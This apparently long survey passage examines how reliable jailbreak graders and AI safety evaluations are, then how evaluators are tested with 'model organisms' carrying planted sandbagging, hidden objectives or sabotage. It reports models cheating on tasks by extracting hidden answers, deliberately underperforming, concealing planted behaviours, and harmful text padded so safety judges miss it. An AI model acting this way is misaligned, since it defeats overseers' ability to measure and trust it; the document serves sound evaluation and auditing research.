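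The correction needs accurate error rates. Estimating the strict grader's specificity from 100 harmless answers would leave a standard error of 3.6 points, which alone would give the corrected 10% a margin of about 8 points either way. If the strict grader reported 12%, the formula would give an impossible success rate of −4%, which probably means that the specificity is wrong for those answers. When a judge is only slightly better than chance, the formula's denominator is close to zero, so the correction magnifies small errors. At a sensitivity and specificity of 0.55, one point of noise in the reported rate becomes ten points in the corrected rate.

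The most serious problem arises when a judge's error rates differ between models or attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true success rate, 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are 46% for the first system, where the judge's sensitivity is 0.76 and its specificity is 0.84, and 60% for the second, where they are 0.90 and 0.70.

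If an evaluator measured only the judge's average sensitivity and specificity (0.83 and 0.77) and applied the correction, the corrected rates would be 38% and 62%, and a false gap of 14 points would grow to 23. Dividing by Se + Sp − 1 widens any gap between two reported rates, real or not. The evaluator therefore has to measure the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this and observe that jailbreak studies rarely do it. They cite an earlier study in which both a rule and a GPT-4 judge often marked a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare on other models.

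### Rankings that reversed and rankings that held

If a grader has the same error rates on every model and does better than chance, the reported rate rises with the true rate. Such a grader can narrow the gaps between models, but it can't change their order except through sampling noise. If two graders rank a pair of models in opposite orders, that is therefore a sign that at least one grader's errors depend on the model.

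Chouldechova and colleagues found one in published results for a jailbreak tested on two Claude models.

| Grader | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT judge | 64% | 36% |

Sonnet looks more vulnerable than Haiku under the rule, but Haiku looks far more vulnerable under the judge. Sonnet's rate is nearly the same under both graders, while Haiku's is 40 points higher under the judge, so the graders mainly disagree about Haiku. The rule may have missed harmful answers from Haiku that didn't fit its pattern, or the judge may have flagged harmless ones. Until someone reads Haiku's answers to find out, a company choosing between the two models can't rely on either ranking.

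Changing the grader doesn't always change the conclusion. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to resist attacks spread over several messages, and compared their method with six other defences on 3,738 conversations. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, answered safely 46.1% of the time on average without a defence, 85.7% with the best of the other defences and 93.4% with the better version of their method. They regraded the conversations with five more judges. The judges' verdicts on individual conversations were only moderately correlated, but the new method kept its lead under all six.

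The lead survived partly because it was large. Suppose the true shares of unsafe answers were 14.3% for the best rival and 6.6% for the new method. The strict grader from the earlier example would narrow the gap from 7.7 points to 5.8, but the order would stay the same. The order would reverse only if the grader wrongly flagged the new method's harmless answers about 6 percentage points more often than the rival's. That could happen, since defences change how a model writes, but it would go unnoticed only if it happened with every judge. A lead of one or two points would be much less secure. Ma and colleagues were testing their own method with judges they had chosen, so the result would be stronger if another team repeated it.

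### What counts as a success

Graders can also disagree because evaluators want them to count different things. METR (2026) says a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Excluding successes that came from cheating roughly halved METR's time horizon for GPT-5.4. How METR treated cheating had a much larger effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

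| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The AI news site Transformer compared these estimates with those for other models in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 11.3-hour estimate puts GPT-5.6 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the 270-hour estimate would put it far ahead of both.

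Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which is probably too harsh in some cases. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which made the interval too wide to be useful. The best rule also depends on the risk being assessed. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do a week of honest engineering should exclude the cheating, but someone worried about a model breaking out of restrictions might consider the cheating itself a dangerous skill.

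Two evaluators who apply the same rule can still get different results if one catches more cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR staff look for suspicious runs by hand, with language models and with keyword searches, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide on the scores. OpenAI asks evaluators to report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much this changed the result.

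METR considered none of the three estimates robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model wasn't far beyond the best existing models and couldn't fully automate AI research. The disagreement over scoring changed the measurement by a factor of more than 20 but didn't change METR's conclusion about risk, because METR had other evidence.

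Automatic scoring can also be too generous when no model has cheated. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored on overall quality as well as on whether it passes an automatic test.

Disputes in jailbreak studies are often about how many attempts the attacker gets. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new attack got 392 tries at each request, while the older one was scored on a single answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

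In a comparison of 17 jailbreaks, asking Llama 2 7B each of 160 supposedly harmful questions once, without a jailbreak, worked 31% of the time. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same questions 50 times each, with high randomness, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the comparison reached 88%, although a different judge scored it.

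Some of those 160 questions weren't harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten questions about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The original study reported a success rate above 80% in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even if a grader had correctly recognised every case of compliance, the result would be poor evidence that the models were unsafe.

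### When people disagree

Human marks are the usual reference for testing a grader, but people disagree too, as the Korean reviewers in the joint exercises did about borderline answers. Schwinn and colleagues checked 90 batches of work from the labellers they had hired and agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether an answer was harmful. If the researchers and the labellers each marked about 22% of the answers as harmful, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.85, far above the figures for panels of judges. But the labellers had to pass a quiz of ten marked examples before starting, so the agreement partly reflects training in one definition.

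That definition covered whether the model was trying to comply, regardless of whether its answer would work, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. A security expert who wanted to know whether the code would help a real attacker might mark it as harmless. Each mark would be correct under its own definition, and a judge that matched one would look inaccurate when compared with the other.

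Even small human errors can make a good grader look bad when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and a careful expert labels 95% of the harmful answers and 95% of the harmless ones correctly. The expert marks 95 harmful answers and 45 harmless ones as harmful, 140 in all. A perfect grader would flag only 95 of those 140, so its sensitivity measured against the expert's labels would be 68%. Two people who mark each answer independently and then discuss their differences can catch many of these mistakes, but they can't resolve a disagreement about what counts as harm unless the evaluator has written down which definition applies.

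## How are graders themselves tested?

To test a grader, researchers collect model outputs, have people mark them, and compare the grader's marks with the human ones. A set of outputs used this way is called a meta-evaluation suite. How its builders choose and label the outputs can affect a grader's score as much as the grader's quality does.

### Building a suite

The outputs used to test a grader should resemble those it will mark in practice. A set full of plain refusals makes almost any grader look accurate, while a set of half-compliant answers makes it look poor. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports a test of the benchmark's grader on 859 labelled answers. The grader missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it should have flagged at least 37.9% of the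 answers in the benchmark itself, even if all were harmless, but it flagged only 18.65% of the answers to jailbreak prompts. The labelled answers were therefore not representative of the benchmark's, so researchers cannot use these error rates to correct its results.

Next, people label the outputs. Nine reviewers labeled the first 40 of MLCommons' answers. Their reliability score was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for whether an answer treated the harm as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gave usable help. One person then labeled the other 819. The 2026 study *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* also used a single annotator for all 534 entries. With only one label per answer, nobody can tell a labeling mistake from a borderline case.

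What annotators know about an output can also sway them. In *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a test of attacks on web agents, annotators marked 1,584 runs in random order without knowing which agent had produced each one. They discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

A majority vote settles disagreements between human labelers faster, but it gives a split decision the same weight as a unanimous one. Dropping the disputed items makes the grader look more accurate. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three experts gave identical labels to 91 of 100 conversations. The grader matched all 91, but only seven of the nine majority votes on the rest.

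Another method is to re-examine the cases where the grader and the human disagree. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) did this for 600 jailbreak attempts, with the relabelling done blind. This corrects some human errors, but nobody rechecks the answers where the grader and the human made the same mistake, so the procedure can raise the measured agreement but never lower it.

The builders should also keep part of the set hidden from whoever develops the grader. Suppose a developer tries ten graders on 100 answers, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. The best of the ten will score about 86% by luck, but its score on a fresh set of answers would be closer to 80%. Maple and colleagues used their labelled set to choose the grader, so that grader's reported error rates may be somewhat too low for answers of that kind.

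Finally, the results should include separate rates for misses and false alarms, because an overall agreement rate can hide a large difference between them. The *AI Security Leaderboard* grader agreed with people on 89.0% of the attempts, but it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks (about 58 answers) and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attempts (about 8 answers).

### Three early sets

HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench all date from 2024, and researchers still use their graders. *HarmBench* came with two classifiers. People developing an attack could check their progress with one but had to save the other for the final score. If they had used the same classifier for both, they might have developed an attack that it counted as successful even though the model produced nothing harmful. The final classifier agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time and the development classifier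 88.6%. The paper also reports 41 errors for the final classifier and 51 for the development one. The 41 errors fit a set of about 600 answers, but 88.6% agreement on that set would mean about 68 errors, so at least one of the development classifier's figures seems to be wrong.

Because StrongREJECT scores answers on a scale, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) measured the average gap between its scores and human scores, and checked whether it ranked jailbreaks in the same order as people did. The grader's scores were close to the human ones on every jailbreak in the study. But people agreed with only 22% of its flags on the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* two years later.

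In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) had three experts label 200 answers to jailbreak prompts. The experts agreed about 95% of the time, and the majority vote became the label. The researchers then added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones and compared six graders.

| Grader | Agreement with labels | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
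| Rule (string match) | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

HarmBench's final classifier had reached 93.2% on its own set. Many of its errors here were false alarms on the 100 added examples, so it would have looked much more accurate without them. Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B as the benchmark's judge because it was about as accurate as GPT-4 and anyone could download it. They barred entrants from using that judge in their attacks or defences, and reserved the right to check submissions by hand.

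### Changing the style, the format or the verdict

A grader may do well on a fixed set of answers because it has picked up on the usual style of harmful ones. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Know Thy Judge* by having a language model rewrite 100 answers from the JailbreakBench set, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. Rewriting could have removed the harm, for instance by dropping a quantity from a recipe, so a human annotator labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the original ones 99 to 100% of the time.

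The researchers also left the harmful text intact and added harmless text around it. A malicious model could do this to evade a safety test. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each judge missed.

| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten as stories | Long harmless text added at the end | Harmless text added at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
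| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

An evaluator who had tested only the original answers would have picked WildGuard, which missed every harmful answer once there was enough harmless text around it. The same added text made ShieldGemma more accurate, so testing one judge wouldn't have revealed how another would react. Each of the 50 harmful answers counts for 2 percentage points, so WildGuard's change from 2% to 12% on stories is only five answers, but its failure on the added text is far too large to be chance.

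RAND, a research organisation, has released software that generates such tests for any judge. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe tests that change an answer's spacing, paraphrase it, make it longer or shorter, or submit it several times unchanged. They tried four judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable throughout. On HarmBench answers, the judges were right 72% of the time on average after a paraphrase, but only 50 to 62% after changes to blank lines, spaces or indentation. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about threats to national security and public safety, they did worse after a paraphrase (58%) than after spacing changes (73 to 83%).

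These figures are too uncertain for choosing a judge, because the researchers used ten samples from each of those benchmarks to save money. A judge that gets 8 of 10 right could have a true accuracy from about 44 to 97%. The scores also compare each verdict with the expected label, not with the judge's verdict on the original, so a judge that is wrong both before and after a spacing change loses a point even though the spacing had no effect. Reporting how often the verdict changed would separate fragility from ordinary error.

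A judge that calls everything safe never changes its verdict, so it would pass any consistency test. RAND's software therefore also rewrites answers so that the correct verdict reverses. On FORTRESS, the judges graded only half of these rewritten answers correctly on average.

The correct verdict on the same answer can also change if the evaluator supplies new facts or a different definition of harm. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges this way. The judges could use new information, but were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with the definition of safety they already applied. An evaluator who writes a new definition into the marking instructions may therefore still get marks based largely on the judge's existing one.

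### Judging an agent's whole run

When an agent works for many steps, the harm may lie in an action halfway through rather than in the final message. R-Judge, an early suite for this problem, has 564 records with about five turns each. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents ASSEBench, which has 2,293 records and covers accidental harm and deliberate attacks. Its annotators flagged the ambiguous cases, and the suite has versions with strict and lenient labels. A grader that does well on the strict version but badly on the lenient one is harsh rather than simply inaccurate.

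Luo and colleagues also built a grader that looks up similar past cases before it decides. It scored 96.3% on R-Judge by F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and precision. With scores that high, R-Judge can no longer separate good graders from excellent ones.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a harder suite of 1,000 runs, 497 of them unsafe. The runs average nine turns and about eight times as much text as R-Judge's. Software planned each run and simulated the tools, and in some runs a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. The suite also includes safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, so a grader can't succeed just by reacting to an alarming topic. According to *AgentDoG* (2026), which also uses the suite, a run counts as unsafe if unsafe behaviour appears at any point, and as safe if the agent noticed the risk and handled it. This rule would have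 settled some of the disputes in the institutes' third joint exercise over agents that began a malicious task and then paused.

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 in the study, at 76.7%. It caught 87% of the unsafe runs but also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. When asked how an unsafe run went wrong, it was right 13.5% of the time. Qwen3-Guard, a model built for safety checks, caught 0.4% of the unsafe runs. Its overall accuracy was still 51.5% because about half the runs were safe and it labeled nearly all runs safe.

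Five reviewers audited all 1,000 runs and changed only five of the safe or unsafe labels. The generated labels may have been good, but reviewers may also be reluctant to overrule a label they have already seen.

Labelling long runs from scratch is slow. *Counsel* (2026) cites an estimate of about two hours for one run on a popular coding benchmark, so three people each labelling the same 1,000 runs would need about 6,000 hours in total. *trajectory-judge* (2026) avoids this labelling by using runs built so that the right answer is already known, which means any flag on a clean run is a false alarm. However, such a suite contains only the faults its builders thought of.

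A transcript may also leave out information the grader needs. For example, an agent might report that it deleted a file when the file is still there. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that can use tools to inspect the environment, so such a judge could check whether the file was deleted.

### What a good score can hide

A test suite can't show that a grader is more accurate than the suite's labels. Suppose the labels are right 95% of the time. A perfect grader would score 95%, while one that copied the annotators' mistakes could score 100%. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 answers and agreed on 93.4%. The model DeepSeek-V3 agreed with one expert on 97.1% and with the other on 94.9%. It may have been more accurate than either expert, or it may have shared some of their mistakes. Finding out would require a third source of evidence, such as a specialist who tests whether the instructions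 in the answers work.

Test suites also become outdated. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested six graders in September 2026, and one of its two labelled sets consists of answers from Vicuna 13B, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A grader that grades those answers correctly may still misjudge answers from newer models, as OpenAI's grader did with Claude's in 2025.

Once a suite is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or not. Eiras and colleagues point out that three of their four judges were released after the JailbreakBench set and may have been trained on it or something similar. MLCommons protects its grader by withholding the component models and prompts. This makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the grader, but it also prevents most outsiders from checking the grader.

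Some sets deliberately contain unusual cases. JudgeStressTest, from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, has 971 answers on which at most one of four judges matched the human label. It helps find blind spots that judges share, but a score on it is a poor guide to accuracy in an ordinary test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also identifies the 41 requests whose answers were easiest to judge. On those, average accuracy rose from 57% to 70% with the same judges.

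An average can also hide the most serious failure. If a suite has 1,000 answers and 20 of them give real help with biological weapons, a grader can miss all 20 and still be 98% accurate. The number of answers can be misleading too. MLCommons' 859 labelled answers came from only 15 underlying requests, while the benchmark covers 11 kinds of harm. At best, most kinds of harm had one or two requests, so the set can't show how the grader would handle different requests about the same harm.

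### Correcting a large run with a small sample

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by labelling a random sample from the evaluation itself. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking judges against human marks on a representative sample, and suggests prediction-powered inference as one way to make the results more reliable. This method uses the grader's marks on every answer and the human marks on a few:

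corrected rate = grader's rate in the large run + (human rate − grader's rate in the sample)

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, people and a judge both marked 1,148 answers. The judge called 47.7% of them successful jailbreaks and the people 30.1%, because the judge made 212 false alarms and only 10 misses. Suppose these answers were a random sample from a larger run, and the judge had also marked 20,000 other answers from that run and flagged 49% of them.

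The evaluator gives each labelled answer −1 for a false alarm, +1 for a miss and 0 if the judge was right. The 1,148 labelled answers include 10 misses and 212 false alarms, so the average is (10 − 212) / 1,148, or −17.6 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 49% gives a corrected rate of 31.4%.

The uncertainty has two parts, one from the small sample and one from the large run:

standard error = √(variance of the corrections / 1,148 + variance of the judge's marks / 20,000)

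The variances are about 0.162 and 0.25, so the standard error is 1.24 points and the 95% interval runs from about 29 to 34%. The human labels alone would have had a standard error of 1.35 points. Reaching 1.24 without the judge would take about 1,370 human labels, so using the judge saved labelling about 220 answers by hand.

A better judge would save far more human labelling. If the judge had been wrong on 5% of the answers, with as many misses as false alarms, the corrected rate would have been as precise as one from about 3,750 human labels. A poor judge widens the interval but doesn't bias the result, provided that the sample is random and the human labels are right. If the judge is bad enough, the evaluator would do better to use the human labels alone.

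As with the correction based on error rates, comparing two models requires a separate sample from each. Simple random sampling also works poorly for rare harms. If a judge flags 200 of 20,000 answers, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten of the flagged ones. It makes more sense for people to label all 200 and a random 800 of the other 19,800. Each missed harmful answer they find among the 800 then represents about 25 in the whole run. Even if they find none, the 95% upper limit for the run is about 74 missed harmful answers.

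### Requirements for a pass or fail test

Correcting a rate requires new human labels for every evaluation. A pass-or-fail test would approve a grader in advance for a stated kind of work, so its test set must meet stricter requirements. The organiser needs a written definition of harm, recent answers from the kinds of models and attacks the grader will face, and labels from several people who work independently and don't know which model wrote each answer. Borderline cases should have their own category, as in ASSEBench, so that a grader doesn't fail for taking a reasonable side. The organiser should keep most of the test set hidden and limit the number of attempts. Approval should cover only one version of the grader, including its model, prompt and cut-off, because changing any of these could change the marks.

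The test also needs a separate pass mark for each quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) divides a judge's reliability into accuracy, resistance to irrelevant features such as length, independence of errors when several judges vote, and whether others can audit the procedure. A high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. In the main study of *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), the results met every requirement for how judges treat cloned answers but failed both strict requirements for usefulness.

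The organiser should also check that graders with better scores on the suite produce better evaluations. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) did this with 931 labelled runs of agents that operate phone apps. Judges that scored well on the suite also estimated the agents' success rates and ranked the agents more accurately. Safety suites need the same evidence, because a grader's overall accuracy may not predict whether it catches the harms that would change a release decision.

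The size of the test set is likely to be the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose a grader must show, with 95% confidence, that it misses less than 10% of the harmful answers of each kind. If the test had 29 harmful answers of one kind, the grader would have to catch them all. A grader with a true miss rate of 5% would do so only 23% of the time. To have about an 80% chance of passing, it would need a test with roughly 200 harmful answers of that kind and no more than 12 misses allowed. For the 11 kinds of harm in the MLCommons benchmark, that comes to about 2,200 harmful answers, plus enough harmless ones to measure false alarms. MLCommons' labelled set has 859 answers, including the harmless ones.

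## Can an evaluator be tested on models whose hidden properties are known?

A reference model has a planted capability or behaviour, so it can test AI evaluators in the way a water sample of known lead content tests chemistry laboratories. Tests of graders start from finished transcripts, but a reference model also tests the steps that produce them, including the choice of tasks, the harness and the elicitation. Researchers usually call such models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

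### Planting a property and checking that it is there

Researchers make most reference models by fine-tuning ordinary models, which means training them further on chosen examples. They can hide a capability behind a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model when it didn't. Such a model might write good code only when the prompt includes the password.

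Researchers can plant a behaviour in a model by training it on conversations that show the behaviour or on documents that describe it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used both methods for 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The documents described fictional tests in which an invented model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, and the researchers told the trained model that it was PRISM-4. Many of the models at first disclosed their planted behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to.

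Giving a model a hidden objective takes several stages of training. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a model that Anthropic had made for an earlier experiment. They first trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the software that scores a chatbot's answers during training. One was a bias toward answers that end with film recommendations. They then trained the model to exploit these biases in its answers, and finally to conceal that it was doing so. They had left five biases out of the second stage, but the model exploited those too. It had apparently learned to seek high scores from reward models in general, which is closer to an objective than a list of habits.

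Whoever hides a capability in a model also has to show that it still exists, because fine-tuning may have destroyed it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute experiment on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Entering the password had to raise each sandbagger's score by at least 10 points on at least one test, and the clean models could score no more than 5 points below the models they came from.

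Models listed as clean also need checking for the planted behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's tool of the same name, which measures how often a model shows a given behaviour. The researchers gave Claude models secret instructions to show one of ten odd behaviours, and compared each model with the same model without the instructions. The tool separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. If a test organiser had listed the ordinary model as clean, an evaluator who reported its self-promotion would have lost marks for a correct finding.

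The controls should also have had similar training, or an evaluator could pass just by detecting fine-tuning. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does this well by pairing each of its five planted models with a control trained on the same user prompts, but always with well-behaved answers.

### Recovering a hidden capability

With a password-locked model, an organiser can measure elicitation directly:

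share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model solves 20% of tasks when locked and 70% with the password, an evaluator who gets it to 60% has recovered 80% of the hidden capability.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, recovered only part of the hidden performance, no matter how many the researchers used. This is a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model may be more skilled than the experts who would write the demonstrations.

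Later researchers made the lock harder to break. For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues built password-locked models and a second kind, called circuit-broken. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that the extra training given to circuit-broken models changes their internal activity when the password is absent, as well as their answers. Developers of a new elicitation method can easily cheat by accident on such models, for instance by using the password to tune it. The 2026 study avoided this by forcing the locked model to begin its answer with set words, which recovers part of the capability without the password.

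An evaluator using the same method can get very different results depending on which reference model the organiser sends. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested a method that alters a model's internal activity while it runs. On password-locked models from an earlier benchmark, the method recovered 99% of the hidden capability in one version of Mistral 7B but only 44% in Gemma 2 9B.

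Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that a useful sandbagger should hold back only where its overseer couldn't find the answer alone, keep holding back under elicitation, and retain the knowledge it withholds. They trained a model to report easy security flaws in code and conceal hard ones, then looked for the concealed flaws in its private reasoning. Earlier kinds of sandbagger, which they rebuilt for comparison, mostly stopped holding back after a little further training, even on unrelated text. The new model resisted further training much better, but only partly when the training was aimed at eliciting the capability.

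Even without sandbagging, the original model found only about 71% of the hard flaws in the test set. An organiser should therefore treat 71% as full recovery, since elicitation can't be expected to reveal knowledge the model never had. If an evaluator's method involves training and the score rises above that, the training has probably taught the model something new.

### Blind tests of whole teams

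In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams investigated the original model, which had been trained to please reward models. They weren't told what was wrong with it, and three teams found the hidden objective. Some of the successful work used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that when Anthropic later had AI agents investigate the same model, interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. Outside evaluators who can only send prompts can't use either method.

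That game used a single model, so a team could not raise a false alarm about a clean one. The UK institute's game had two sandbaggers and three clean models. In the first phase, the evaluating team of three or four people could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, they could also train the models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar game that Anthropic ran in 2026, with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two clean ones.

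| Game | Time | Planted models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, without training the models | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| UK, with training | 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Anthropic, a person with an automated agent | 2 hours | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

After the first phase, the UK team was confident that only one of the five models should be deployed, and that model was a sandbagger called Cedar. The planters had trained it to imitate a smaller model's mistakes, which made its errors look genuine. They had also given some models distracting habits, such as using double negatives, which helped make clean models look suspicious.

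Once the team was allowed to train the models, it trained Cedar on a single correct demonstration. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team raised its estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The same training would probably have exposed the other sandbagger, Oak, but the team ran out of time to try it on the hacking tasks where Oak was underperforming. The team had suspected Oak in the first phase but now lowered its estimate to 49%. Training also raised the scores of some clean models, so improvement alone didn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

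Anthropic's game was much easier because its saboteurs weren't trained to hide. An automated agent called Petri produced about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a researcher who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits looked through the results. Petri's report alone pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these weren't apparent from the overall averages or the summary. The researcher found them by reading the worst-scoring conversations.

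The clean models made the game harder because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the average scores of two of the three saboteurs didn't stand out. All three would have been obvious from their scores if compared with Sonnet 4.5. If an organiser chose very well-behaved clean models, an evaluator could pass this test by noticing that some models were generally odd, without finding any sabotage.

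### Testing automated auditors

Human teams are expensive and can't repeat a test once they know the answer, whereas an automated auditor can start afresh each time. AuditBench has 56 reference models, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of planting them, and two kinds of training against confession. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a current agent might well do better. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

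With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many opening passages, which the tested model continued as plain text outside the chat format. Another tool, meant to make the tested model more honest, lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because it led models to report faults they didn't have.

Access to Petri's transcripts also lowered the rate slightly, to 30.9%, though it helped with some hidden behaviors and hurt with others. With Petri, the agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 of 64, down from 60. The agent relied on Petri's reports and explored less on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's first version with its standard instructions, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage.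 Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* announces that Petri now includes Bloom and that a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, has taken over its development, so the result may not hold for the current version.

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without lowering the score. The 58.0% is therefore a detection rate without a false-alarm rate. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives a similar figure for another of Anthropic's agents, which found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. An evaluator who reported ten suspected behaviours for every model would do well on such a test, but the reports would be useless to a developer in practice.

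The organiser's test needs to cover an automated auditor's settings. Bloom uses one model to play the users and tools in its scenarios. When Claude Opus 4.1 played them, a planted habit of becoming increasingly enthusiastic raised the behaviour score by about 6 points on a 10-point scale. With GPT-5 in that role, the difference was about 1 point, so an evaluator could have missed the habit.

The auditor's scenarios may also look artificial, which would matter for a model that behaves well when it suspects a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how hard it was to tell Petri's coding conversations from real ones. The realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when Petri had real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The tested models cheated about as often either way, so the artificial scenarios hadn't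 noticeably changed their behaviour. A reference model trained to misbehave only in realistic settings would be a stricter test of the auditor.

### How many reference models?

The games with five models are too small to measure an evaluator's skill. An evaluator who catches 60% of planted properties would catch all three of Anthropic's saboteurs 22% of the time. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate detection rates from one team and ten models, five of them from a practice game.

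Suppose an organiser wants to pass evaluators who catch 90% of planted properties and fail those who catch 60%. If the results on different models are independent, the binomial distribution gives each evaluator's chance of passing.

| Models with a planted property | Catches needed to pass | Chance that a 90% detector passes | Chance that a 60% detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 59% | 8% |
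| 10 | 9 | 74% | 5% |
| 14 | 12 | 84% | 4% |
| 17 | 14 | 92% | 5% |

Seventeen models give a reasonable test of detection, but an evaluator who flagged everything would pass it, so the organiser also needs clean models. Distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 10% from one of 40% takes 17 clean models, and an evaluator passes by flagging no more than three of them. A good evaluator would pass both parts 84% of the time.

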